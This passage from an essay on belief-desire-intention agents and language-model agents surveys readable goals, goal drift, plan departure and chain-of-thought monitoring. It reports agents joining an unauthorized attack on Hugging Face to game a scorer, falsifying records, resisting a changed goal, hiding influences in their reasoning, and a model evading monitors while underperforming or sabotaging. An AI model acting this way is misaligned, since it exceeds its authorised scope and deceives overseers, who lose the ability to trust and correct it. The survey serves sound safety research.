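- A *reconsideration policy* specifies which changes should make the agent plan again, and how often it may do so.

This is much the same structure as Bratman and colleagues' filter and override, with a language model supplying the options. The execution monitor would also have caught the fault in the five-rule aircraft program, which resumed its old plan without rechecking the wind.

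Nowaczyk illustrates the proposal with an agent that diagnoses electrical faults in a fleet of autonomous vehicles. When a vehicle reports overheating, the language model suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It drafts a plan to fetch detailed temperature readings, run a simulation and, if the risk is high, reduce the vehicle's power. The agent is allowed to carry out this plan because its tools include reading data, running simulations and making limited, reversible changes to the vehicle's power.

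Suppose the model instead diagnoses faulty firmware and proposes installing an older version. The agent has a tool for reading the firmware's status but is not allowed to change the firmware.

| Stage | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|
| Recording the belief | Stores "the firmware may be faulty" as a hypothesis, with its source |
| Considering the plan | Compares each step with the permitted tools and rejects the installation |
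| Falling back | Leaves the vehicle unchanged, gives a short explanation and alerts a person |
| Revising | Lets the model draft another plan if new evidence arrives, and applies the same checks |

The code checks only the proposed step and the agent's permissions, so it rejects the installation no matter how persuasive the model's argument is. The person who receives the alert can still decide that the model was right.

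A bad plan that uses only permitted tools is harder to catch. The agent can schedule service visits, so the model might propose calling in the whole fleet at once. Each request would be correctly formatted, and the filter would stop the plan only if somebody had set a limit on the number of vehicles. The rules can also fail if they rely on a false belief. If the model misreads the simulation and reports a low risk, a rule that reduces power only when the risk is high will leave an overheating vehicle at full power. Code should therefore take the risk figure directly from the simulator.

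Repeated attempts also make a filter more likely to accept an unsuitable plan. If it wrongly accepts 2% of such plans and the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 10% after five unsuitable plans and 64% after fifty. Nowaczyk recommends budgets and termination rules, which would limit the number of attempts as well as the cost.

The vehicle agent is an imagined example, so it provides no measurements of how well the checks work. *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype with a similar rule, which uses a conventional machine-learning model rather than a language model to estimate whether a building was occupied. Its BDI agent accepts confident estimates and otherwise uses hand-written plans or gives no answer.

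### Neglected research or outdated machinery?

Nowaczyk wants builders of language-model agents to reuse the older ideas rather than reinvent them. Others think much reinvention is already happening. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that the field's rapid growth may lead people to misunderstand or abandon principles that agent researchers established over decades. They regard "agentic AI" as essentially a new label for an old field. They also report that some researchers in the old field complain that many systems described as multi-agent lack real autonomy and social interaction.

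Agiollo and Omicini use the term *eliminativism* for the tendency to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary. They concede that leaving these concepts out may be quicker, and may have no bad consequences in a simple system with few agents, but they argue that it weakens the engineering of larger systems.

Some papers cite the older work but classify it oddly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats BDI agents as a way of modelling human thought and discusses agents that do practical tasks under a separate heading, although engineers built OASIS, a BDI system, to manage air traffic.

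Critics object that the older rule-based systems fail whenever a situation falls outside their rules. Bădică and colleagues themselves make this criticism of the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers had to collect experts' knowledge and write it down by hand, and the work involved kept such systems from wider use. Ciatto and colleagues make the same point about BDI agents, and NatBDI's trouble with the broken stove supports it. Agent researchers have also been slow to adopt language models in their own tools. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds language model calls to the agent language ASTRA, reports that little such work exists for established agent toolkits and that a proposed extension of the Jadex family has not been built.

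This criticism is strong against hand-written plan libraries but weaker against the rest of a BDI agent, including its separate store of beliefs. Bădică and colleagues point out that telling a language model the name of a company's new chief executive affects only the current conversation. Changing what the model has learned requires retraining it, which is expensive and may also change other things about the model. A program with a belief store can replace one entry and use the new name from then on.

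Builders of new agents who neglect BDI research may reinvent a list of goals or a check on permissions. This wastes some effort, but their agents may still work well. The greater danger is that they repeat faults BDI researchers already know about, such as resuming a half-finished plan after its conditions have changed.

The experiments on ChatBDI, NatBDI and generated plan rules cannot settle the dispute, because none of them compares a BDI agent that uses a language model with a simpler agent that uses the same model. Such a comparison would have to give both agents the same tools and information. It would also have to change the circumstances partway through a task, when explicit commitments and rules for reconsidering them should make the most difference.

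## The argument that readable goals make capable agents safer

A separate list of goals can be worth having just because it makes an agent easier to build. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), arguing that people are far less likely to lose control of the most capable future agents if those agents keep their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language.

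They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for them means an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. A *misalignment catastrophe* happens if people lose control of such an agent and humanity dies out or never recovers. A system is fully aligned, in their sense, if it is acceptably unlikely to seek power. The argument has five steps:

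1. The harder it is to align AGI, the more likely a misalignment catastrophe becomes.
2. A language-model agent can store its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, and its program determines how the language model uses them.
3. People can then predict the agent as they predict one another, from what it wants and believes.
4. This makes the agent easier to align, because it eases three problems that arise when designers train a neural network to pursue a goal.
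5. Developers can build AGI in this way, and probably will.

### Predicting an agent from its files

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes a job, relationships and goals. The program adds whatever the resident observes to a file of sentences. A language model scores these memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones and draws general conclusions from them. It also writes a daily plan, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running for local office and spends the day asking people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

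Someone who had read Sam's file that morning could have predicted that he would go out and talk to voters. Whether he would exaggerate his achievements was harder to predict, because a goal and some beliefs usually leave several means open. The aircraft program had the same readable goal before and after it delayed flight B. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out the argument that power helps with almost any goal, so even someone who knows nothing about a rational agent's final goals can predict that it may seek power as a means. A harmless goal in the file therefore doesn't rule out power-seeking, and a supervisor would need to read the plans too.

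Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their argument doesn't require the agent to have real beliefs or desires. People can predict the agent as long as it behaves as though it had them. In an earlier version posted online, they wrote that such agents "have desires and beliefs", while in the published abstract they wrote that the agents "function as though" they do. The change doesn't weaken the argument, because a supervisor can use a prediction without knowing whether the agent really has desires.

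But the argument does depend on the agent behaving as though it had the particular goals in its files. The *stated goal* is the one people can read in an agent's instructions, memory or plan, and the *operative goal* is the one that best explains and predicts what the agent does. If Sam's file listed winning the election as his goal and he spent every day fishing, people could still predict what he would do from his apparent desire to fish, but not from the file.

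### Three problems with trained goals

*Reward misspecification* occurs when a system's reward formula fails to capture what its designers want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program received points for hitting targets along the course, and learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

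The designer of a language-model agent can write "put the red bricks on top of the blue ones" instead of a formula. A model with ordinary common sense would not count flipping a brick over as stacking it. This is an advantage, but developers used reward to train the model that interprets the sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves report that training on human approval can teach a system to mislead its judges. One robot learned to hold its arm between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball, and language models trained this way tend to tell users what they expect to hear. An agent with such a model might have the right goal in its file but still write plans to please whoever reads them.

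*Goal misgeneralization* can occur even when the reward is right. A system learns a goal that works in training but differs from the intended one, and the difference appears only in new situations. Researchers trained a program to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need, because it had learned to treat collecting them as a goal in itself. Another program learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it was later given a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem, because its training hadn't distinguished colour from shape.

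A designer can tell a language-model agent that keys are for opening chests, or that shape matters and colour doesn't. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) claims that language-model agents face a higher risk of goal misgeneralization than language models that only produce text. This is compatible with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, which compares language-model agents with agents that learn their goals from reward. The survey also counts harm from vague or changing objectives as misgeneralization, and stating goals in ordinary language does little to prevent that.

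Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test their claim on a hard case. An agent mining the seabed from a submersible, out of contact with anyone, discovers an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede that the agent might carry on mining, but reply that a person might too. They add that the agent's reasoning would probably still be readable, though nobody in this example could read it. An automatic monitor on board, which they also suggest, would be more useful.

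The third problem is *uninterpretability*. A neural network's vast number of parameters don't correspond to separate features of the world, so its output is hard to explain in terms of reasons. People can't see inside each other's brains either, but they can ask about beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the files make an agent understandable in terms of its beliefs and desires, although the model that writes the plans remains as opaque as before. They expect that if GPT-4 listed the pros and cons of a plan, the list would reliably match how it would change the plan in other circumstances. They don't test this claim, but it is the most important one to test, because if it is false, the agent's written reasons may have little to do with its choices.

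### From 10% to 2%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate the effect on risk by starting from probabilities that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Each probability is conditional on AGI having arrived and on the rows above it being true.

| | Carlsmith | Smaller cuts | Larger cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than unaligned AGI that performs similarly | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
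| Some systems receive inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | About 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

They expect readable agents to lower the first probability "very substantially", because people can tell such agents what to do and add constraints such as "do not harm humans". They expect the second to fall moderately, since fewer inputs should lead to power-seeking. The third should also fall very substantially, because people or simpler AI systems can read the agents' plans and disable any agent that is planning to seek power.

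In the example with smaller cuts, "very substantially" means by 50% and "moderately" means by 25%. The first and third probabilities fall from 0.40 to 0.20 and the second falls from 0.65 to 0.49, so the risk is 0.20 × 0.49 × 0.20 × 0.95, or about 1.9%. In the other example, the cuts are 90% and 50%, and the risk falls to 0.05%.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the risk should fall by about a factor of ten. One example reduces it by a factor of about five and the other by a factor of 200, so ten is a judgement that lies between them. The result depends most on the percentage assigned to "very substantially", because that reduction applies twice. Changing it from 50% to 90% makes the final risk 25 times smaller, while changing "moderately" from 25% to 50% makes it only 1.5 times smaller.

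Both of the large cuts depend on the stated goals and plans governing what the agent does. If the goals and plans don't govern its behavior, writing down a goal won't align the agent, and reading its plans won't reveal that it is misaligned. Both cuts would then fail together, but the calculation assumes that one could succeed where the other had failed. The third row applies only to futures in which aligned AGI has proved hard to build despite readable goals. In many of those futures, the files would probably be misleading, so monitors that read them would miss the danger.

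The overall risk estimate depends heavily on how likely the files are to govern the agents' behaviour. Suppose someone is 90% sure that they do. She accepts the 0.05% figure if they do and keeps Carlsmith's 10% if they don't. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. This matches the reduction Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose, but almost all the remaining risk comes from her 10% doubt. If she were only 50% sure, her estimate would be about 5%, even if the agents posed no risk when the files governed their behaviour.

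### A model with aims of its own

One reason to doubt this argument is that the language model may not serve the agent's stated goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, GPT-10, that has unexpectedly developed goals of its own. If an agent used GPT-10 to plan a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly advances its own goals.

They reply that this would be very difficult for the model. Nobody tells it that its answers control an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works, so it has no reason to mislead and no way to tell which answers would help. Its parameters also don't change while the agent runs, so to pursue a long-term plan it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

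The first part of this reply was reasonable for agents like those in Smallville, whose programs sent a general-purpose model separate requests to score a memory or draft a plan. It fits current agents poorly. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes agents with long-term memory, planning modules and verifiers built around the model, and says the leading AI companies are focusing on such agents. As of 2026, developers commonly tell the model in its prompt that it is an agent and list the tools it can use.

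The point about memory is stronger, but a model can act on a consistent preference without storing a plan. If it favours one caterer, it can recommend that caterer whenever the party comes up and give a sensible reason each time. The preference would not appear in any file, and a reader would have to compare many decisions to notice it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest some safeguards. GPT-4 could grade each plan for danger, and the agent would stop if a plan was rated too dangerous. The agent could also act only on plans that ten copies of the model all recommended. The copies would probably share any hidden aim, so their agreement would be weak evidence of safety. A separate model is a better check, although it can catch only dangers that are visible in the plan. Developers could also keep the model at GPT-4's level and improve the agent's memory and tools instead, but they have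 not chosen to do so.

A model can write misleading reasons without having hidden aims. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes followed a hint in the prompt about the right answer, then argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an agent's prompts would contain no such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make the error when they tried similar prompts. But an agent that reads messages and web pages will often encounter other people's suggestions, and its program may copy them into the next prompt.

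### When developers reward the whole agent

Readable agents also have to compete with other designs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language-model agents may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and that poor performance would shift investment towards reinforcement learning. They suggest a compromise in which separate modules learn narrow skills from rewards, such as how to use a particular tool, while the agent still plans in natural language.

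The compromise fails if developers reward the whole agent for completing tasks. Suppose a language-model agent for QF001 often writes "use the standard approach" in its plans and receives a reward whenever the aircraft lands on time. If it succeeds more often when it treats those words as an instruction to take the slot of the flight ahead, training will reinforce that use, because the reward does not depend on what a controller would understand by the words. The controller would then misread the plan, even though it would still be in English.

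The other two problems would also return. A reward for punctual landings leaves out the delay to other aircraft, and the agent may learn a goal that matches the intended one only in its training cases. The goal written in its file would still be "land at 19:00 without delaying other flights".

A defender can fairly reply that an agent trained like this no longer has the recommended design, but the conclusion then depends on what developers choose to build. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their reduced probabilities already take this into account. They expected developers to adopt the design because it was more capable than its rivals, easier to instruct, and attractive to customers and governments that want explanations. As evidence of its capability, they cite Voyager, a language-model agent that did well at tasks in Minecraft.

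The 2023 prediction that language-model agents would attract heavy investment was correct, but developers now widely use reinforcement learning to train the models inside these agents, often on the same kinds of task that the agents will perform. Such an agent may still keep its goals and plans in readable files, but reward has partly shaped how it uses them. The 2023 argument depended on the assumption that designers could avoid shaping agents through reward by stating the goal in words.

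### What carries over from classical BDI agents

Rao and Georgeff made a more modest case for identifiable beliefs, desires and intentions. They said these make communication easier and systems simpler to build, maintain and verify. An agent can have these benefits without being safe. The aircraft program kept readable records and still requested a low speed in a strong wind.

Rao and Georgeff did make a stronger claim for their logic, that designers can specify and verify agents that show "all and only the desired behaviours" if they know how the environment changes and which behaviours they want. Nobody could meet those conditions for an agent that has to organise a party in an ordinary town. Language-model agents are appealing because nobody has to list the situations or the right responses beforehand.

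In a classical BDI agent, guarantees about behavior also come from the interpreter, regardless of the words used in the data structures that Rao (1996) described. In a language-model agent, ordinary code can guarantee that every prompt includes the goal, but not what the model will do with it.

| Guarantee in a classical BDI agent | Does the 2023 design inherit it? |
|---|---|
| People can read the stored goals, beliefs and plans | Yes |
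| People can change an entry without retraining anything | Yes, although other memories may repeat the old entry |
| The agent can use only the actions its programmers gave it | Yes, if ordinary code carries out the actions, but this means little if one of them is "run any program" |
| A goal can trigger only the plan rules written for it | No, because the model can compose a new plan |
| The conditions recorded for a choice are the ones that the program checked | No, because the model can write a reason that did not affect its choice |
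| The same records and selection rules always lead to the same choice | No, because the model may answer the same prompt differently |
| A model checker can explore every choice the agent might make | Only for the code around the model, unless the checker allows for every possible answer |

Some of the classical guarantees already fail once a BDI agent uses a planner or learns from experience. Losing the guarantees in the second half of the table is still serious, because they connected what people could read with what the agent would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the model's common sense to make that connection instead. This may work very well in practice, but it depends on how a particular model behaves, so it has to be tested for each one.

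### An obedient agent in the wrong hands

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deliberately leave out catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts for the sake of argument that their design makes agents easier to align. He objects that this would also help terrorists, criminals and hostile governments build agents that reliably do what they want, and he thinks the harm would probably outweigh the benefit.

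Yum's first reason is that some harms, such as the release of an engineered disease, can't be undone. Second, malicious users can act quickly, while a medical system has to go through testing and regulation. Third, it is easier to cause harm than to keep a benefit going. Readability could encourage misuse, since a group that wanted a biological weapon but feared the AI's mistakes might feel safer if it could read the AI's plans. Yum doubts that developers could prevent this by restricting access or training models to refuse, because software gets leaked and users find ways around safeguards.

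Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum lists good and bad uses of well-aligned AI, such as cancer detection and mass surveillance, and argues that the bad ones outweigh the good. Kirk-Giannini objects that many of these uses would happen anyway as computer vision and language models improved, so the right comparison is between how likely each outcome is with the design and without it. Yum's list also omits the misalignment catastrophe that the design is meant to prevent. Yum does say that misaligned AI often fails harmlessly, but his examples are things like bad translations and strangely merged photographs. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about advanced agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

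This reply is right about the comparison, and it shows that Yum has not established that the design does more harm than good, but it doesn't establish the opposite. If readable goals cut the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10% to 1.9%, the risk of an equally bad catastrophe from misuse would have to rise by about eight percentage points to cancel the gain. If they cut it only from 10% to 9%, a rise of one point would be enough. Yum adds that merely believing such agents are easy to control might encourage malicious groups. If that belief were false, the design could increase the risk from misuse without reducing the risk from misalignment.

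## Whether stated goals govern what language-model agents do

The 2023 argument for readable goals depends on three conditions, each of which can fail. The stated goal has to shape the agent's plans, the plans have to shape its actions, and the reasons it writes down have to be the ones that affected its choices. In a classical BDI agent, ordinary code enforces all three. For example, the interpreter carries out the next step on the stack. A language model usually has the plan in its prompt but chooses each action anew.

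### Drifting from an assigned goal

Researchers call it *goal drift* when an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal in its instructions. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found some drift in every agent they tested, over records more than 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions instead. No stock served both goals, so the agent's holdings showed which one it was pursuing:

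drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the assigned goal − money in stocks that serve the other goal) / total money

A fund with 80% of its money in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones scores 0.2. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but the scores of all the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed close to zero.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after that model had drifted from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Sonnet that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the assigned goal. This matters outside the experiment because agents often continue unfinished work from another agent or an earlier session.

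Another of their tests bears more directly on control. A model ran the fund for 15 steps with the profit goal, and the researchers then rewrote its instructions so that the goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. If a programmer replaces a classical agent's goal and deletes the intentions that served it, the interpreter has nothing left of the old goal to act on. In this test, the record of their own earlier trades was apparently enough to keep some models pursuing the old goal.

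The test used ten runs per setting and models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how often current models drift. An inherited record had a different effect in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients, but Menon and colleagues call that evidence preliminary. They also found no easy way to tell in advance which models would drift. Qwen3-235B came third, behind the two GPT-5 models, in a short test of whether a model follows its standing instructions when a user's message contradicts them, yet it was among the models that drifted most.

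### Departing from a written plan

Coding agents often receive a plan in their instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such plans "only advisory", because nothing in the program enforces them. They examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix reported bugs, across four models and eight versions of the plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and then check the patch.

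Each run's score is the geometric mean of three numbers, which measure whether the agent covered the phases, did them in order and added no others. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has done two of the four phases, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small did the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easier bugs, and the two DeepSeek models often left phases out or changed their order. When Liu and colleagues deleted the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still reproduced bugs. When the plan put the patch first, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug before patching it. These models seem to have learned a way of working in training that they sometimes follow instead of the plan they receive. Repeating the plan every five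 steps raised the success rate and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. All four models did worse overall without a plan, but each fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, often because the plan had led it to write a faulty test and then keep patching the code to pass it. Much of this gain was due to chance, since only 4 to 16 of these bugs per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between runs.

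An agent might follow a plan more closely if it had written the plan itself. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as following the plan if every step the researchers could check happened in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
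|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (websites) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The models kept to longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to between 53% and 92% of their shortest plans and to none with more than ten steps, although few plans were that short or that long.

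Oota and colleagues also tried enforcing the plan in ordinary code. The model declared what type of plan it wanted, such as a fixed sequence or a set of subgoals, and the program passed the task to an executor built for that type. If the plan has an order, the executor guarantees that the order is followed, much as a BDI interpreter does. Success rose from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain in ALFWorld may have come from extra attempts, because the best executor there tries several plans and keeps the best result. Enforcement can't make up for a poor choice of plan type. For every model and task, using the best single type throughout would have worked better than letting the model choose.

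### Leaving the permitted scope

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

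Each agent had to break into a test program through one named vulnerability and was told it would fail if it used any other route. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the named vulnerability. The agents also wrongly believed that a scorer would read their records to check how they had succeeded. Many therefore stopped looking for a legitimate solution and tried to learn how the scorer worked, which was the main reason for the attack.

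A classical agent with single-minded commitment would have dropped the goal once it concluded that the goal was impossible, but these agents replaced it with the goal of getting a passing score. Their instructions had not changed, so a supervisor who read only the instructions would not have predicted the attack.

A supervisor who read the agents' reasoning could have seen that some of them knew the attack was unauthorized. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board at the height of the attack joined in. Wijk and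 colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did.

Wijk and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, with many agents in more than one group. These figures are rough because the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail and found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though all the cases found were small tests.

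### Do written reasons show what affected a choice?

The agents' openness in July doesn't show that their reasoning was complete. Researchers can test for completeness by planting a hint in a question, as Turpin and colleagues did. The hint might be a claim that a professor favours answer B. If the model gives that answer only when the hint is present, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

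*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes two studies of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention hints that had influenced them, disclosing some kinds as little as 25% of the time. A later study of twelve open-weight models searched for words connected with the hint and found them in 87.5% of the reasoning written before answering but in only 28.6% of the answers. A supervisor who sees only an agent's final explanation may therefore miss most of what the full reasoning would reveal. But a word search can't distinguish "the professor says B" from "I chose B because the professor says so", so even 87.5% may overstate how often the models disclosed the influence.

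Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in a crucial step, the model probably didn't rely on that step. The results depended on the task as well as the model, so a controller can infer little about decisions on landing slots from a good result on arithmetic.

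The model may also need its written steps only for hard problems and be able to solve easier ones without them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on school mathematics, where a program can check every step, and found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning. Models with swapped reasoning still answered well until the problems became large, which fits this view.

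Even reasoning that reflects the model's choice is useful only if the reader can judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three OpenAI models as a jury to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one of the three models under review, the jury gave the right grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Two human experts with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible.

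### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra's reasoning also reveals less, because the model is less likely to write incriminating information there and better able to control what it writes. Forkast gives OpenAI's scores for this control as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

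If the monitor's flags depend partly on written reasoning, the two findings can't be interpreted separately. Suppose Sol commits 100 violations and the monitor flags 80 of them, while Astra receives 40 flags. If the monitor also catches 80% of Astra's violations, Astra has committed 50. If it catches only half of them, Astra has committed 80, and most of the apparent improvement comes from the monitor missing more violations.

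*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI did nothing in some tests to change what the model revealed, and in others gave it an incentive to evade monitoring. Given that incentive, Astra escaped detection when it deliberately underperformed, and sometimes when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

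On 9 September OpenAI added caveats to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card now says that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take into account the model's awareness of being tested. It also says that its measure of how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored covers only what the model writes down. A model that stopped writing such thoughts would score better even if they still affected its behaviour.

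Astra uses a "looped" design, in which the network can pass information through the same layers several times before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable.

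### Inferring the operative goal

When an agent's files and reasoning may be incomplete, one way to try to infer its operative goal is to list possible goals and compare what each would lead the agent to do with what it does. In the investment test, suppose an agent pursuing profit buys a profitable stock 90% of the time and an agent pursuing low emissions does so 10% of the time. Each such purchase multiplies the odds in favor of the profit goal by nine, so an observer who started with even odds would reach 729 to 1 after three purchases.

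This works because Menon and colleagues made the two goals require opposite purchases. In contrast, an agent for QF001 whose goal is to land on time and one whose goal is to land on time without delaying other flights will both slow down on most days. To tell which goal the agent has, the observer has to wait for or construct a case in which it can land on time only by taking flight B's slot.

The method can also make confusion or incompetence look like a different goal. GPT-5-mini drifted when its instructions did not make clear that it had to reinvest the money already in its portfolio, but kept to the goal under clearer instructions. In another version of the test, the agents had to cut emissions first and switch to profit later. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, several models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission ones. Menon and colleagues count this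 as drift, because the instructions were explicit and the same models had managed the change in other settings. The holdings alone can't show whether the old goal still influenced these models or they were bad at carrying out the new one.

A second method uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect steps in a model's security reasoning, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers could train probes for goals in the same way if they had labelled examples of the model pursuing each goal.

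But classifiers that read only the written reasoning did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected what the model had just read, rather than anything that determined its answer. Li and colleagues tested this by removing one probe's pattern from the activations. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is some evidence that the pattern affected the answers, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A separate study of hints from authorities used seven kinds of internal analysis and found no compact cause for the changed answers.

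A probe also detects only what its designers trained it to detect. One trained to distinguish a profit goal from a low-emissions goal would not reveal that an agent was trying to please its scorer.

### How much can a monitor catch?

There is a good case for reading agents' reasoning despite these faults. The July agents wrote openly that they were exceeding their instructions, and the twelve open-weight models usually mentioned the hints they had followed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites Guan and colleagues (2026), who found most current frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. It also cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can do only by writing out their reasoning. These are often the long, complicated tasks on which an agent could do the most harm. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says monitoring has helped its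 researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, and the company now monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools.

Monitors are most useful when many agents misbehave or one does so repeatedly. If a monitor had a 10% chance of detecting each agent that joined an attack, and the chances were independent, it would detect at least one of fifty such agents more than 99% of the time. The same monitor would miss a single irreversible act 90% of the time.

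The chances of detection may not be independent across runs either. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark on which monitors did worse when a planted cue affected mainly the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the steps leading to it. A monitor could miss a cue of the first kind every time, however many runs it reads. Developers can also accidentally make monitoring harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also describes experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising bad reasoning during training produced models that still cheated but wrote harmless-looking reasoning.

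A detection rate measures how well one monitor did with one model on a set of test cases, so it can't serve as a guarantee the way a model checker's result can. Astra's results show how much the rate can change from one model to the next. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.
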